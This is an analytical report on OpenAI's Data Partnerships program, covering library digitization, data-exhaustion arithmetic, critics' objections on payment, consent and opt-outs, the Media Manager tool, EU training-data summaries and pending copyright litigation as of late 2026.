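OpenAI has also worked with other libraries. When it approached the Boston Public Library, the library insisted that anything it digitized be open to everyone, which would have suited the archive but ruled out a private dataset. OpenAI committed $50 million to a group of research institutions that included the University of Oxford, whose Bodleian Library has been digitizing rare texts. None of these library projects, including Harvard's, is known to have come out of Data Partnerships.

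### How much time a million books would buy

A million books make almost no difference to when developers run out of text. Suppose that training datasets start at a size D₀ and grow 2.4 times a year, as Epoch AI estimated. They will reach the size of a fixed stock S after ln(S/D₀)/ln(2.4) years. If someone adds x tokens to the stock, they will reach S + x slightly later, and the difference between the two dates is

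delay in years = ln(1 + x/S) / ln(2.4)

This calculation uses figures from Epoch AI and Harvard, but it is not a forecast by either. With 300 trillion tokens for S and 0.242 trillion for x, the delay is about 8 hours. If developers train on the books five times, x is 1.21 trillion and the delay is about 40 hours. A one-year delay would take another 420 trillion tokens, or more than 1,700 collections the size of Harvard's. Iceland's 4 billion words, counted as 5 billion tokens, would delay the date by about 10 minutes.

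The sum treats all tokens as equally useful, so it leaves out the value of rare languages and subjects. Burkert and colleagues report that Icelandic accounts for 0.038% of the pages in a 2026 edition of Common Crawl. A dataset of 13 trillion tokens with the same proportion of Icelandic would contain about 5 billion Icelandic tokens, roughly as many as Iceland supplied. The comparison is rough because web pages vary in length, Icelandic words usually take more tokens than English ones, and some of Iceland's text was probably already on the web. Still, Iceland's contribution could have nearly doubled the amount of Icelandic in such a dataset while adding about 0.04% to the total text.

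## What critics objected to and how OpenAI answered

Direct criticism of Data Partnerships is scarce. Most coverage of the launch described the program without judging it. Searches found only three reports that expressed doubts, and a critical article by an academic ten months after the launch. Criticism of how OpenAI obtains data is far more common, and includes a dozen lawsuits and many of the briefs that outside groups have filed in them. Much of this broader criticism is about people who never agreed to contribute anything.

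Lazzaro's *OpenAI's next big bet* (2023), a Fortune newsletter published five days after the launch, was the most critical of the three reports. Lazzaro pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned compensation or data ownership, and that private datasets would improve OpenAI's models and "therefore its bottom line". Lazzaro also found it hard to ignore that OpenAI wanted data it could not easily find online after it had "scraped the internet as it pleased". Voicebot.ai's *OpenAI is Looking for Partners in Building Generative AI Training Datasets* (2023) was milder, calling it an open question whether OpenAI could find enough data ethically. The language industry had more to gain, and MultiLingual's *OpenAI seeking partners for AI training models* presented the program as a way to improve OpenAI's data, particularly in languages other than English.

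### Payment and consent

OpenAI invited some owners to contribute data while others were suing it for using their work without permission. The Authors Guild, an advocacy organization for writers, sued seven weeks before Data Partnerships launched, and the New York Times sued seven weeks after. The open call let organizations choose whether to contribute, but it did nothing for authors whose books OpenAI had already copied without giving them that choice.

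OpenAI's main answer is that it did not need permission. In *OpenAI and journalism*, its response to the Times, OpenAI (2024) argued that training on publicly available internet material is fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. According to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, OpenAI and Microsoft contend that models learn from works and do not reproduce them, while publishers see unlicensed copying that produces competing products. Even if OpenAI wins on the law, the question of whether owners should have had a say would remain, and OpenAI partly conceded this when it wrote that "legal right is less important to us than being good citizens".

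On that basis OpenAI offered publishers an opt-out, which the Times used in August 2023 to block its crawler. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, and a block has no effect on models that have finished training. A block also covers only the publisher's own site, so the crawler can still collect articles reposted on other sites unless those sites block it too. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2024 that such blocks were an incomplete solution, because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears.

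OpenAI also told the Times that no single source mattered much to what its models learned. *AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question* (Moreno, 2024) reports that Anthropic argued something similar when music publishers sued it. Anthropic called the 500 songs at issue a tiny fraction of its training data and said it could never license enough material "at any price". This argument explains why one publisher has little bargaining power, but it is a poor reason to pay nobody, because a company could say the same to every publisher in turn and still need their combined work to build the model. Justin Hughes, a law professor, told Moreno that the dispute was "just a fight about the cost of the inputs".

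The argument and OpenAI's claim to potential data partners that their content would help its models understand their fields can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Thousands of sites cover a presidential election, so a model loses little without the Times's coverage. Iceland, however, could supply a large share of the good text in Icelandic. A partner therefore has the most bargaining power when its material has no substitute.

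### What the payment rule means for open archives

In the same May 2024 statement, OpenAI said that it does not pursue paid partnerships for "purely publicly available information". It restated the rule in 2026 in its training summary for GPT-6 Astra. The rule is commercially understandable, since few companies pay for what they can download free, but it gives archives a reason not to make their material public.

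Suppose two regional archives hold equally good collections of letters, but only one puts its letters on the web. OpenAI can crawl that collection for free, but it may have to pay for the other, which is kept on the archive's own servers. The archive that did more for the public has nothing left to sell. A third archive that is planning to digitize its letters may see this and decide not to publish them online.

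Developers may pay more for exclusive data. Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Moreno that open datasets would not be very valuable to developers in the long run, because their competitors have the same ones.

Common Crawl, a non-profit that runs an open archive, says it is the primary training dataset for every large language model. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, told Moreno in January 2024 that it had always given its data away and had no plans to stop. AI companies could use the data without asking or paying. Many of the complaints against those companies mention Common Crawl, though not as a defendant. It stopped archiving the Times's site at the newspaper's request, so the dispute over commercial training shrank a free archive that academic researchers also use.

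The rule does not prevent OpenAI from funding work that becomes public, as it did with its gift toward Harvard's book dataset. Such funding can offset the incentive to keep material closed. An archive is better placed to ask for this funding before it publishes its material, as the Boston Public Library was when it insisted on open access to anything it digitized.

Some organizations that represent public collections support OpenAI's legal position anyway. The American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries joined a brief in favor of fair use, along with the American Council of the Blind and two technology trade groups, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Libraries depend on fair use for some of their own copying, so they have reasons to defend it that are unrelated to OpenAI, and their support does not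 mean they like the payment rule.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. It agreed that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. The distinction matters to anyone with an open collection, because people who read a page's content in a chatbot have little reason to visit the page. Iceland's writers set a different limit, accepting the use of their manuscripts only in shuffled fragments.

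### Media Manager and OpenAI's other promises

On 7 May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool meant to address the weaknesses of website blocks. Creators would tell OpenAI which works they owned and whether it could train on them. OpenAI would then identify those works across many sources, in text, images, audio and video. OpenAI aimed to have the tool in place by 2025.

Creators objected at once. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, reported a musician's complaint that the offer ignored the copying OpenAI had already done. Ed Newton-Rex, an advocate for creators, said most creators would never hear of the tool, but OpenAI would still use it to defend "mass exploitation of creative work". Wolters Kluwer's *Open AI's vison for a social contract*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, argued that for the tool to recognize works and keep them out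 of training, owners would presumably have to give OpenAI samples and detailed information. This would have given OpenAI a huge database and direct contact with owners for negotiating licences. According to the post, large rights holders could benefit from this too.

OpenAI missed its target for releasing Media Manager. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported in January 2025 that the company had stopped mentioning the tool. In the last update, in August 2024, a spokesperson had said it was still in development. BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) also reported that OpenAI had not delivered it. In September 2026, responding to a question on the EU's form about the opt-out methods it honored for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed robots.txt but not Media Manager. It would have had good reason to mention a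 working tool there, so it probably never released one.

The Kluwer post concluded in 2024 that OpenAI's statement offered "little in terms of concrete commitments". OpenAI promised to create "mutually beneficial partnerships" and explore "new economic models", but gave no way to tell whether it had succeeded. The post also pointed out that EU law already requires companies to respect opt-outs in commercial text and data mining, so OpenAI was presenting a legal duty as part of its mission. Americans had more to gain from the promise to respect opt-outs, because US law has no such duty. Media Manager was the only goal in the statement with a date, and its failure supports the post's skepticism.

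### Privacy and control by one company

Engadget predicted at the launch that people would watch closely how OpenAI handled partners' data, especially the private datasets. It recalled that Samsung employees had leaked sensitive data to ChatGPT. OpenAI had partly addressed this concern in advance by telling partners that it did not want personal information. Removing that information, if it works, protects people named in a dataset but not an organization's own secrets, which were the problem at Samsung. Partners using the private track, which was meant for confidential material, had to rely on OpenAI's promise of access controls.

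Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems at the University of Sydney, made a broader argument in *OpenAI's data hunger raises privacy concerns*, published in September 2024. Gal (2024) connected OpenAI's wish for "as broad a training dataset as possible" with the company's other recent moves. OpenAI had signed deals with publishers including Time, the Financial Times and Condé Nast, which Gal thought could let it study people's reading habits. It had also invested in the webcam company Opal and helped launch Thrive AI Health. Altman had co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that said it had scanned the eyes of more than 6.5 million people. Gal argued that control over so many kinds of data could let OpenAI profile people in detail and exert significant influence over them.

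Gal wrote that there was no evidence that OpenAI planned to combine these sources. The argument is therefore about what the company could do, and even then parts of it are weak. Investing in a webcam maker does not by itself give OpenAI video from the maker's customers, and Worldcoin is a separate business. Data Partnerships fits the argument especially badly, because profiling depends on the personal information that OpenAI asked partners to leave out.

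That exclusion, however, applies only to partners. OpenAI may train on ordinary users' chats unless the users opt out, and people tell a chatbot things that no newspaper archive would contain. Gal's privacy concern applies more strongly to OpenAI's users than to its partners.

Concentrating data in one company can be a problem even when none of it is personal. If many archives gave private datasets to OpenAI alone, it could train its models on information that competitors could not get, and people who wanted that information from an AI would have to use OpenAI's products. The Open-Source Archive would have been a good answer to this concern, but OpenAI is not known to have released it.

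### Whether outsiders can see who contributed

These concerns are hard to check because outsiders cannot see whose data OpenAI used. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

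The rule took effect in August 2025, and OpenAI was slow to comply. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had failed to publish a summary in the required form. OpenAI had one for GPT-5.5 by 9 July 2026, when the research group AIAL assessed it, but the model had been on the EU market since April. Enforcement began on 2 August, which may explain the timing. OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* presents the summaries as fulfilling the company's obligations.

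AIAL gave the GPT-5.5 summary 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. The section on private data scored 35% for transparency, the lowest of any section, partly because it lacked recommended information. It got full marks for usefulness, but only because AIAL found the little information it contained easy to understand. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled or mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

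The EU asks developers to list these private datasets on its form only "if publicly known", so OpenAI can withhold a confidential partner's name. OpenAI answered "N/A" for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But it had publicly named Iceland as a partner, and Iceland's government said in 2024 that OpenAI had used its text in every model since GPT-4 Turbo. Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for leaving out partners who asked for it, but not for leaving out one OpenAI had already announced. OpenAI may have dropped the Icelandic text by 2026 or counted it under another heading, but readers of the summaries cannot tell.

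### The copyright cases in late 2026

By late November 2026, no court had ruled on OpenAI's fair-use defense. In the suits by authors and news publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, both sides had asked for a ruling without a trial. They had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). The authors allege that OpenAI downloaded their books from pirate websites, as the Authors Guild (2026) explained when it filed its motion. OpenAI's 2024 argument about publicly available material does not obviously cover such downloads.

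Law360 reported in *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* that the US government supports the fair-use defense. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs, but most outside briefs favor the copyright owners, according to Harfield's (2026) *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI ...' Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners*. Harfield wrote for the Copyright Alliance, which filed one of the briefs.

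Rulings in other cases are mixed. In 2025, two California judges found fair use in cases against Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI relies on both decisions, but the Copyright Alliance (2026) calls that reliance misplaced in its brief. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of points of law to train a competing search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, noted that the tool was not generative AI, so the decision may not help the authors much. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized the court for protecting the summaries at all.

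If OpenAI wins in New York, it can keep paying only for material that it cannot get from the open web. If it loses, owners of copyrighted work on the open web will also be able to sell it licenses. Neither outcome would benefit archives of public domain works, because nobody needs permission to copy those works.
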